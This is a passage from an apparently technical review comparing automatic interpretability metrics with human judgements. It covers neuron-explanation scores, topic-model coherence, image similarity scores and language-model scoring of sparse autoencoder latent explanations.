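AUROC here is the probability that the neuron activates more strongly on a randomly chosen photograph that fits the explanation than on one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Recall is the same for "animal" as for "ibex", and AUROC is nearly the same for "young ibex" as for "ibex". The correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept, calculated over all photographs, is lower for both "animal" and "young ibex" than for "ibex".

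*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two tests for metrics. One adds wrong labels to an explanation and the other removes correct ones, and a sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Several common metrics failed, including recall and AUROC. Any evaluation that mixed the examples that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones also failed. Bills and colleagues calculated some of their simulation scores this way. The problem therefore lies in the choice of examples and affects automatic scores as much as human ones.

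### How small errors swamp a rare concept

Correlation over all inputs is a better measure, but it requires someone to label every input and is very sensitive to mistakes. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that labelling 50,000 images for a single neuron and explanation would cost about $600. Doing this for a few thousand neurons could cost $1 million.

Suppose an explanation is perfect, so that its true correlation is 1, but raters give the wrong answer on a fixed share of images. The measured correlation would be:

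| Rater error rate | Concept in half of the images | Concept in 1 image in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 13% | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 23% | 0.54 | 0.04 |

With an error rate of 1%, raters would correctly mark nearly all of the 50 ibexes but would also wrongly mark about 500 other photographs, so about ten of every eleven marks would be wrong.

Real error rates are much higher. Oikarinen and colleagues put the rate at about 23% for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%, and paid them the equivalent of about $12 an hour.

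Having several people rate each image and taking the majority answer helps only to a limited extent. If raters err independently 23% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 13% of the time with three raters and 3.5% of the time with nine. Even with nine raters, the measured correlation for the ibex neuron would be only 0.16.

Carelessness isn't the only cause of these errors. Oikarinen and colleagues measured agreement among raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a test with ordinary image categories, crowd workers scored 0.40, while three of the researchers, rating a sample of the same material, scored 0.77. In the main study, which used machine-written explanations, the workers' kappa fell to 0.27 for one image model and 0.19 for the other. Some of the explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", gave raters little information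 to judge by.

### Choosing which images to show

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost with two techniques. The first concerns which images people see. If āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the concept label, each with its average subtracted and divided by its standard deviation, the correlation over N images is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i$$

Most images contribute almost nothing to this sum. In the ibex example, a random sample of 180 photographs would contain no ibex about 84% of the time. Sampling is more efficient when each image's probability of being picked is proportional to the size of its contribution, |āᵢc̄ᵢ|. The labels aren't known before the study, so the researchers estimate them with SigLIP, a model that links images with text. They then correct for the uneven sampling, so an image that is ten times as likely to be picked as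 under random sampling counts a tenth as much.

SigLIP may also miss an image that does show the concept, so the researchers mix sampling based on SigLIP's estimates (weighted 80%) with random sampling (20%). Every image can then still be picked, and none counts more than five times as much as it would in a random sample. This technique, called importance sampling, reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

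However, the saving depends on how well SigLIP already knows the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron and no rater errors, the researchers compared the relative error of the estimated correlation under both kinds of sampling:

| How well SigLIP recognises the concept (AUROC) | Random sampling | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 45% | 30% |
| Above 0.99 | 68% | 9% |

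About half of the neurons were in the last group. Guided sampling was no better than random sampling for concepts that SigLIP hardly recognises, so human studies remain expensive for the concepts on which a model's judgement is least reliable.

### Combining uncertain ratings

The second technique replaces the majority vote with a probability. Starting from a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has rated the image, Bayes' rule raises it for each "yes" and lowers it for each "no", by an amount that depends on the error rate. With an error rate of 23%, three ratings give these probabilities:

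| Ratings | Majority vote | Prior of 5% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yes | 1 | 0.66 | 0.997 |
| Two yes, one no | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| One yes, two no | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The 5% prior is the same for every image and reflects how rare most concepts are. With this prior, two "yes" votes out of three are weak evidence, whereas a majority vote would treat them as certain. The prior can also come from SigLIP and differ between images. This makes better use of few ratings, but the model's estimate can then outweigh the raters' votes. In the last row, the result is 73% although two of three raters said "no", because SigLIP gave a high prior.

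This technique cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the study by a factor of about 40, from $90,000 to $2,160. A 2025 draft reported larger savings, about 30-fold from sampling and 5-fold from combining ratings, which reduced the cost from $108,000 to $720. The draft used half as many images, two ratings per image instead of three, and a rater error rate of 13%. The later estimate of that rate is nearly twice as high, so it is also uncertain how noisy the human standard is.

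### Which explanations won

The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Five methods explained each neuron, and three people rated each of 180 images per explanation, for a total of 540,000 ratings. These are the average correlations over both models, calculated from the detailed results:

| Method | People, 5% prior | People, SigLIP prior | SigLIP alone |
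|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DnD | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 times "dog" plus 1.5 times "cat", but here it could use only one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range of a neuron's activation. MAIA and DnD use language models to write freer descriptions. These were sometimes the best explanations of a neuron, but their quality varied more, and they were often too specific because both methods relied on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly.

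The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on how much SigLIP contributes. The winning version of the method uses SigLIP to find its concepts, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. With the 5% prior, it still beat three of the other four methods, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either image model. SigLIP alone ranks the five methods in the same order as human judgements combined with a SigLIP prior. The 5% prior moves DnD from last place to third, though the differences among the bottom three are small enough to be noise.

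All the correlations are low, partly because of rater errors and partly because many of the neurons are hard to describe. One neuron in ResNet-50, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. By contrast, several neurons in ViT-B-16 had explanations with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that methods based on language models might do better on SAE latents, which tend to have fewer meanings. They also caution that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge.

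### Dividing the work between people and models

The study shows that researchers can combine human ratings with a model's judgements. In a test on ten neurons with known image labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, or as 100 human ratings combined with a SigLIP prior. The best approach depends on the budget. Below 100 ratings per explanation, the model alone is best, and between 100 and 1,000 the combination is. Above 1,000 ratings, which cost about $4 per explanation, human ratings alone are best. These thresholds come from common image categories that SigLIP identifies well, so for less familiar concepts, people would probably need fewer ratings to outperform the model.

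Cost is a good argument against having people score every unit, but a much weaker one against having them check a metric, because that takes only a sample. At $2.16 per explanation, scoring the nearly 12 million active latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would cost about $26 million, while scoring a thousand would cost $2,160. A sample of that size could include units with low, middling and high scores.

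### Four questions that divide the two views

Better sampling makes human judgement cheaper, but it doesn't settle when a metric can replace it. That depends on four questions:

- **Do the scores agree with people?** If interpretability means being understood by people, a metric that fails here is measuring something else. Agreement between people sets the ceiling, and it can be high on well-designed tasks such as the intruder test.
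- **Do high scores show that the units reflect real structure in the model?** People may not be a sufficient safeguard, since they too can see patterns in examples from a system with nothing meaningful in it.
- **Are the scores stable enough to compare methods?** A score can be right on average and still be too noisy, or too dependent on arbitrary settings, to show which of two SAEs is better.
- **Do high scores predict usefulness?** If a metric reliably picked out units that help researchers find hidden behaviours, they would have a reason to use it even where it disagreed with human raters.

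## Agreement of training statistics and cluster scores with people

Topic-model researchers compared automatic scores with human judgement long before SAEs became common. Their usual training statistic was held-out likelihood, the probability a trained model assigns to the words of unseen documents. Like an SAE's reconstruction loss, it measures how well the units capture the data, whether or not a person can understand them.

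### Held-out likelihood and word intrusion

Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) does not restrict how a document mixes topics. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats the topics in a document as nearly independent, and the correlated topic model allows some topics to occur together. The researchers held back a fifth of the documents to measure likelihood. They then used the topics in word intrusion tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with eight workers per topic.

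The correlated topic model predicted unseen documents best in most comparisons, but people found its topics the hardest to read. LDA usually did best with people. Within each kind of model, adding topics tended to raise the likelihood and lower the share of people who found the intruder. One LDA topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

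The study is often cited as finding that likelihood and readability are negatively correlated, but the evidence for this is thin because each trend line runs through only three points, one for each number of topics. The test may also have put the correlated topic model at a disadvantage, because an intruder word from a related topic can fit in with the other words. However, LDA and pLSI also generally did better than that model when people had to find the topic that did not belong to a document. The safer conclusion is that choosing a model by likelihood does not reliably give readable topics.

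Chang and colleagues also scored each topic by the average similarity of its words according to WordNet, a database of word meanings. This early kind of cluster score had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's success.

### When coherence picks a winner and people do not

Topic modellers then switched to coherence, which scores a topic by how often its top words occur near each other. Scores from the most common version, NPMI, had agreed with people's judgements in tests on older models such as LDA. Neural topic models later reached much higher coherence. Hoyle and colleagues found that all forty papers in their survey claimed better coherence for a neural model, and that none had checked this systematically with people.

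The researchers ran the missing test on LDA and two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI. They trained the models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics per model and dataset. At least fifteen crowd workers judged each topic, either by rating how related its words were on a scale of 1 to 3 or by finding an intruder word. The researchers chose this number to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. By that standard, the eight workers in the 2009 study were too few.

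D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second. In the human evaluations, D-VAE did better on the intruder test, but LDA did better on ratings, where the averages all fell between 2.5 and 2.8. For single topics, the Spearman correlation between NPMI and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the reference corpus. Noise in the human scores is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement with NPMI, since one worker's scores correlated at 0.75 with the average of the others.

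To see how often coherence scores would mislead someone choosing between models, the researchers pooled the 150 topics from each dataset, drew two random sets of 50 and treated them as the output of two models. They repeated this 1,000 times. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, people's scores showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases. The lowest such rate for any coherence score was 19%. When NPMI showed no significant difference, people's scores differed in 47% to 78% of cases.

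These topics show where the two disagree:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

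The first topic consists of abbreviations from company earnings reports, which appear close together but mean little to most people. The second comes from property listings. It makes sense to someone who knows that the newspaper prints them, but crowd workers did little better on it than the 17% expected from guessing. The words in the last two topics are plainly related, but writers may seldom use them within ten words of each other, the distance used in this version of NPMI.

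Unfamiliar words explain part of the disagreement. Workers said they knew most of the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. When the researchers removed answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but coherence still exaggerated the differences between models.

The first row of the table also shows that two human tests can give conflicting results. Most people could find the intruder among the earnings abbreviations, but they gave the topic a poor rating. A metric's agreement with people therefore depends partly on which question people are asked.

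### A specialised corpus with trained readers

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested coherence on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*. Five philosophy students took intruder tests on topics from six modelling methods, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. The students had training in the subject, so unfamiliar vocabulary should have mattered less. Each test showed four words from a topic and one intruder, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

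| Method | Coherence | Rank by coherence | Rank by intruder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72–0.80 | 1 | 6 |
| CFMF | 0.69–0.72 | 2 | 5 |
| CFMF-emb | 0.67–0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| NMF | 0.59–0.67 | 4 | 3 |
| BERTopic | 0.52–0.62 | 5 | 1 |
| LDA | 0.47–0.55 | 6 | 4 |

The students found the intruder in 90.0% of tests for BERTopic, which had the second-lowest coherence, and in 69.3% for Top2Vec, which had the highest. The Spearman correlation between the coherence and intruder-detection rankings is −0.6, but with only six methods this could easily arise by chance. The confidence intervals for individual models are also wide, and BERTopic's score was 100% with 10 topics but 82% with 54. The study gives good reason to doubt coherence as a measure of interpretability in this field, but it does not show that higher coherence makes topics worse.

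The choice of intruders could also have favoured some methods. The students did slightly worse when the intruder was similar in meaning to the topic's words, and intruders for BERTopic and Top2Vec tended to be less similar. After Prouteau and colleagues corrected for this, BERTopic's score fell by 1.35 percentage points and the ranking stayed the same, with Top2Vec last.

Diversity, another automatic score, agreed better with people. It is the share of different words among all the topics' top words. To test it, five other students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. The researchers deliberately mixed topics that were close in meaning. Top2Vec had almost no repeated words, and it also did best on this test. The match was looser below first place, because CFMF-emb came second with people despite its lower diversity than CFMF. The students also agreed with each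 other much less on this task than on the intruder test, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69.

### Judging a topic by its documents

All of these scores concern a topic's words, but most people use topic models to sort documents. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a test that is closer to this use:

1. A person reads seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic and writes a label for it.
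2. The person sees seven more documents, one at a time, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the label.
3. The person ranks those seven documents by how well they represent the label.

A topic scores well if people's ratings and rankings put the documents in the same order as the model does. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of document pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 1 means complete agreement, and a τ of 0 means the two orders agree on half of the pairs.

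The researchers tested LDA, a neural topic model and BERTopic on Wikipedia articles and summaries of bills from the US Congress, with eight topics per model and dataset. LDA did best and BERTopic worst, and for several BERTopic topics the model's order tended to reverse people's. BERTopic had come first on the philosophy students' intruder test, which used different texts, but the contrast shows that readable top words don't guarantee a sensible assignment of documents. The researchers suggest that BERTopic may leave relevant documents out of a topic because it places each document in a single cluster.

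They then ranked the topics by people's scores and compared that ranking with others. These are the values of τ:

| Ranking compared with people's | Wikipedia, ratings | Wikipedia, rankings | Bills, ratings | Bills, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| One person left out of the group | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

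On Wikipedia, NPMI clearly failed, because one person could predict the others' ranking of topics fairly well and NPMI could not. The bills are less informative, because even one person's ratings hardly predicted the others' ranking, so no metric could be expected to do much better.

The last two rows show language models that were given the test in place of a person. To see whether the models could replace people, the researchers compared each model's answers, and each person's, with those of everyone else. On single documents, 56% to 71% of the time, GPT-4o mini matched the group at least as well as a randomly chosen person did. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figure was only 22% to 36% on Wikipedia. The researchers gave the models a small allowance in this comparison, as is common when the people are crowd workers. Each person had judged only one topic, so the researchers also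 had to combine answers from different people into composite annotators.

A capable language model can therefore stand in for one crowd worker on this task, but less easily for a group, because disagreement among several people is a sign of a bad topic. On clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories, agreement between people was at least 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the topic models, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.74.

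### Similarity scores for images

Cluster scores have agreed better with people on images. The user study in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested the monosemanticity score (MS), which is the average similarity between images, weighted by how strongly the images activate a unit. For each of 1,000 pairs of units, three workers saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each unit. They chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing", and the study used the majority choice. The units included neurons of the image model CLIP and latents from three SAEs.

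People and MS chose the same unit in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were:

| Difference in MS | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 383 | 95% |

For the largest score differences, between 0.8 and 0.9, people agreed with MS 93.5% of the time according to the paper's main text and 100% according to its appendix. The researchers selected pairs to cover the whole range of differences, but differences this large are rare in practice. In SAEs like the ones they used, scores have a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.19, so two latents picked at random would typically differ by about 0.2. At that difference, people agree with MS about two times in three.

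Dreyer and colleagues tested three of the SemanticLens measures on Mechanical Turk. For the clarity measure, people compared two sets of images and rated how easy each was to understand. For polysemanticity, they said whether a set had one theme, several or none. For similarity, they saw three sets of ten images, two from one neuron and one from another, and picked the odd one out. The computed measures correlated with people's answers at above 0.74.

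Those correlations come from selected participants. The researchers dropped results from people who did badly on questions with a known answer. In the similarity study, they also dropped people whose confidence did not fall as the sets became more alike. They kept 218 of 306 results, but only 59 of 108 in the similarity study. Removing careless workers is reasonable, particularly when the pay rewards speed, but these filters may also remove people who honestly saw the images differently from the embedding.

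In the odd-one-out task, people found the right set 85.6% of the time, while choosing by embedding similarity was right more than 97% of the time. The right answer depends on which neuron the images came from, so a metric can find it more often than people do. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that computed measures can be more reliable than human judgement. That is a fair conclusion about telling neurons apart, but as a measure of what people can understand, the metric overestimates their understanding in the cases that it gets right and they get wrong.

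### Accuracy, sparsity and reconstruction

For a vision model, the nearest equivalent to held-out likelihood is accuracy at classifying new images. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the accuracy of nine models with how well people understood their units, as measured by the task in which people predict which of two images activates a unit more strongly. They sampled about 84 units per model and had 30 people judge each unit.

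The models' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did about equally well on all of them, choosing correctly around 80% of the time when they had real photographs as examples. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model. When the examples were computer-generated images instead, more accurate models tended to be harder to understand. These results don't support using accuracy as a sign of interpretability, though they come from the easiest version of the task, which used images from the extremes of a unit's activation range. People did far worse on harder versions.

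The human results also raise doubt about whether clarity and related scores can rank whole models, even if they agree well with people on single units. Dreyer and colleagues report that by their measures, vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks tend to be less interpretable. The human results fit the finding on transformers, but GoogLeNet is a small convolutional network and none of the newer models was more interpretable to people. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Dreyer and colleagues scored only the next-to-last layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units throughout each network.

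The user study of MS gives some indication of how people would judge SAEs that differ in reconstruction. The researchers compared a standard design, BatchTopK, with Matryoshka, which trains nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activations. In SAEs with four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, BatchTopK explained 77.1% of the variance and Matryoshka 74.1%. Matryoshka had the higher average MS despite its worse reconstruction, but only by 0.04 (0.23 against 0.19). When two units differ by that amount, people agree with MS barely more often than chance, so it is far from clear that they would notice any difference between typical latents from the two designs.

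Sparsity makes a bigger difference. The SAE with about one active latent per image had an average MS 0.3 higher than the one with about 50, but its reconstruction was much worse. People agree with MS in roughly three-quarters of pairs with a gap that large, so they would probably find typical latents from the sparser SAE more focused. This is an inference from the scores, since the user study did not compare SAEs with different sparsity.

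### Why the image scores agree better

Part of the contrast between images and topics comes from which units the researchers compared. In the MS study, people agreed with the score in 95% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5, but in only 61% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 between NPMI and people means that NPMI would rank two random topics in the same order as people do about 64% of the time. MS might look no better than NPMI if researchers tested it only on similar units. The topic models in the 2021 study were already similar, because each was the version with the best NPMI out of 164.

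Agreement also depends on what people are asked. MS measures how alike a unit's images are, and the workers judged how alike its top images were. They did not have to name the concept or predict where the unit would activate. The human test therefore favors narrow units, as the metric does. The *PROXANN* test is more demanding, since people have to apply a topic's label to new documents. NPMI is calculated only from the topic's top words, so it can't detect when the model has assigned the wrong documents to the topic.

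Human ratings and metrics may also cover different examples. MS uses every image that activates a unit, but workers saw only the 16 images that activated it most strongly. Agreement between MS and the workers is therefore evidence only about the strongest activations.

Subject matter is another likely reason. Both image studies used ImageNet, a collection of photographs mostly of animals and objects people recognise. Coherence failed most clearly on financial abbreviations and philosophy articles. SemanticLens is also meant for specialised uses, and Dreyer and colleagues apply it to a model that detects skin cancer, but their user studies did not ask doctors to judge medical images.

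MS is much higher with CLIP's embeddings than with DINOv2's, but both versions agreed with people on about four in five pairs. The similarity measure in SemanticLens agreed with people better when it used newer versions of CLIP. All of these embeddings come from models trained on large numbers of photographs. There is less reason to expect the same agreement for text, because length and style can dominate a text embedding. The MS researchers leave a version for text to future work.

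## Agreement of auto-interpretation scores with people

People can do most of the tasks that produce auto-interpretation scores, so researchers can compare people and language models more directly for these scores than for coherence or reconstruction loss. How well people and models agree depends heavily on what the people were asked to do.

### Human ratings of explanations

Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on 700 passages of text, using their four-point scale, and compared each explanation's average rating with its automatic scores:

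| Score | Spearman correlation with ratings | Pairs of latents in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 61% |

The last column uses the correlations to estimate how often a score would put two randomly chosen latents in the same order as people do. The estimate assumes that scores and ratings follow bell curves.

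A correlation of 0.69 is good enough for rough filtering but not for picking out the best latents. If a researcher kept the tenth of latents with the highest fuzzing scores, then under the same assumption about 95% of them would be in the top half by human rating, but slightly fewer than half would be in the top tenth by human rating. Anyone relying on a single latent, such as one labelled "deception", would still need to look at it.

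With only 81 explanations, the true correlation for fuzzing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.8, so its lead over simulation and detection may be due to chance. Its lead over surprisal and embedding is too large to be due to chance. The rating task also favours fuzzing, because raters saw which tokens were active and judged whether the explanation described them, which is nearly what a fuzzing scorer does. Surprisal and embedding treat the text as a whole. Detection also tests the explanation on inactive texts, so it may sometimes disagree with the raters because it detects flaws that the rating task did not test for.

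Part of a score may not depend on the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined OpenAI's simulation data, which list each neuron's most strongly activating texts first. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity on the first five texts had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, pooled over neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. On natural text cut at random points, the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. One scorer reached 0.331 there with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so its score clearly depended on the explanations. People's ratings of an explanation can't be expected to agree with a score that a rule can match without using the explanation. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best result that ignores the explanation.

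### Intruder tests with people and models

Paulo and Belrose gave people and language models the same intruder test without explanations, in which one of five passages does not activate the latent. They used 56 latents from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters.

People found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Most latents had only 10 to 20 human trials, and the resulting noise alone would probably limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.9.

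The researchers also compared other models and other scores with the human results, this time using Pearson correlation:

| Task | Judge | Correlation with people's intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Intruder test | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| Intruder test | QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Intruder test | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Intruder test | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
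| Fuzzing | Language model | 0.69 |
| Detection | Language model | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | Embedding model | 0.48 |

Changing the task lowered agreement with people more than changing the judge did, as long as the judge was reasonably capable. The smallest Llama was not, and found the intruder only 27% of the time. Fuzzing and detection also depend on an explanation, so a poor explanation of a clear latent would lower their agreement with people.

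Models usually scored lower than people on the same latents. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests the models don't rely on convoluted patterns that people can't see. In the SemanticLens study of images, by contrast, the embedding found the odd set more often than people did.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers were their own raters. They had designed the test and knew how the highlights were placed, so newcomers might do worse and agree less with Claude. The researchers did mix the order of the latents to limit what they could learn from one trial to the next.

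On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. Each latent had only three to five trials, so if the two people had seen different passages, noise would probably have limited their correlation to around 0.6. They may therefore have judged the same passages, in which case the 0.87 shows that they agreed about those passages but is weaker evidence of whether a few trials can measure a latent reliably.

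Paulo and Belrose also tested Llama 3.1 70B on the version in which all five passages activate the latent, but one at a different strength. If a latent had one meaning and was either on or off, accuracy should be close to 20%. Llama found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time. Many latents therefore seem to change meaning with activation strength, and a single score averages over those meanings.

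### Example embedding scoring

Example embedding scoring is a cheaper substitute for the intruder test. It takes N passages that activate the latent, with embeddings **e**ᵢ⁺, and N that do not, with embeddings **e**ᵢ⁻. It then takes one more passage of each kind, **q**⁺ and **q**⁻, and measures how much closer each is to its own group than to the other:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q}^+, \mathbf{e}_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q}^+, \mathbf{e}_i^-)\Big)$$

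$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q}^-, \mathbf{e}_i^-) - \sum_i \cos(\mathbf{q}^-, \mathbf{e}_i^+)\Big)$$

If an activating passage has an average similarity of 0.45 to other activating passages and 0.30 to the rest, Δ₊ is 0.15. The final score is the AUROC of these differences over many draws.

Most scores were close to 0.5, the value for guessing. Only the strongest tenth of activations scored clearly higher, at 0.64 to 0.70. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the small, 22-million-parameter embedding model responds to the whole passage and doesn't treat the highlights as marking the active token. This method is in effect a cluster quality score for text, and its correlation of 0.48 with human judgements adds to the doubt about whether the good results for images carry over.

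### When experts judge the explanations

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne asked whether automated explanations were good by human standards. They took the first 50 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE and explained them with Delphi, the software that implements the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues. A good explanation had to cover most of the latent's activations, be brief, remain accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

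Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described inputs when the latent was better explained by its effect on output. Two were wrong, including one that gave "short substrings" for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long, such as an 89-word list of days and times for a pattern that a person described in 14 words.

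At least ten of these failures concern effects on output or readability, which detection and fuzzing don't measure. A bad human verdict and a high score can therefore both be correct. For example, latent 11 predicts words related to applications. Delphi's explanation omitted this and described the inputs, but scored 85.5% on detection.

The researchers then had interpretability experts write explanations for 27 latents. The experts used Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, to try out prompts and to see what happened when they changed a latent's activation. An AI agent with similar tools also wrote explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and did the scoring:

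| Source of explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' explanations scored highest for only one of the 27 latents. Either the scorer handles careful explanations badly, or the experts' explanations really predict activity less well.

### Was the scorer or the expert at fault?

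One latent allows a fairly direct check. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation, that the latent activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

Suppose the test had 100 activating texts and 100 others. The scorer got 195 answers right with Delphi's explanation, so it must have accepted at least 95 of the activating texts, presumably because they contained "so far". The expert's explanation also covers "so far", so a scorer that applied it properly would accept the same texts. To get only 118 answers right, it would have to be wrong about 77 of the 100 other texts. That many random texts can't plausibly contain "thus far" or "to date", so the scorer must have misapplied the explanation. It may have looked for "so" and "to" on their own, which appear in a large share of English text.

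The pattern across latents also suggests that the scorer is responsible for the gap between experts and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped latents by how much of their activation fell on a single token. If the experts had misunderstood the latents, they should have trailed Delphi most on those with complicated patterns. But averaged over the three tests, the gap was largest for the five latents most dominated by one token, where experts scored 70.0% and Delphi 89.5%. For the five most diffuse latents, experts scored 59.5% and Delphi 76.2%. The groups are small, but it is hard to believe that experts missed the one word that a latent mostly responds to.

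In the study by Paulo and colleagues, explanations written by a person scored about as well as a model's, so scorers do not always give human explanations lower scores. The experts in the later study tried to include edge cases and weak activations, which may have made their explanations harder to apply.

Other cases are less favourable to the experts. One expert's explanation, that latent 7 responds to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An explanation with no useful information should score about 50%, so this one pointed the scorer towards the wrong texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that it was accurate in manual testing, but someone who makes up their own test sentences may not think of the ordinary sentences on which the explanation fails. For latent 11, the expert correctly described the latent's effect on output, but the explanation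 scored only 55% because detection tests whether the scorer can recognise inputs that activate the latent.

Experts and Delphi had nearly the same embedding scores, but their explanations could still differ in accuracy. Embedding scores mostly reflect whether an explanation and a text are about the same subject, and they agreed least with human ratings in the earlier study.

On balance, the scorer looks like the larger problem. A better test would give both sets of explanations to people who have never seen the latents and ask them to predict activity. This is practical, because in *Explanations that Transfer* the averaged predictions of five medical experts correlated at 0.81 with whether the units were active.

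The user study by Boggust and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because people had to use the descriptions to write phrases that would activate a latent. The results slightly favoured structured descriptions over free text, although the two kinds had similar automatic scores. The study used only twelve latents, which is too few to show that the scores fail to measure something people need, and the researchers leave that question open.

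Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence for a ceiling on scores, caused by latents that no short explanation can capture. Such a ceiling may exist, but it would limit every method's score, so it can't explain why the experts scored 27 points below Delphi on detection.

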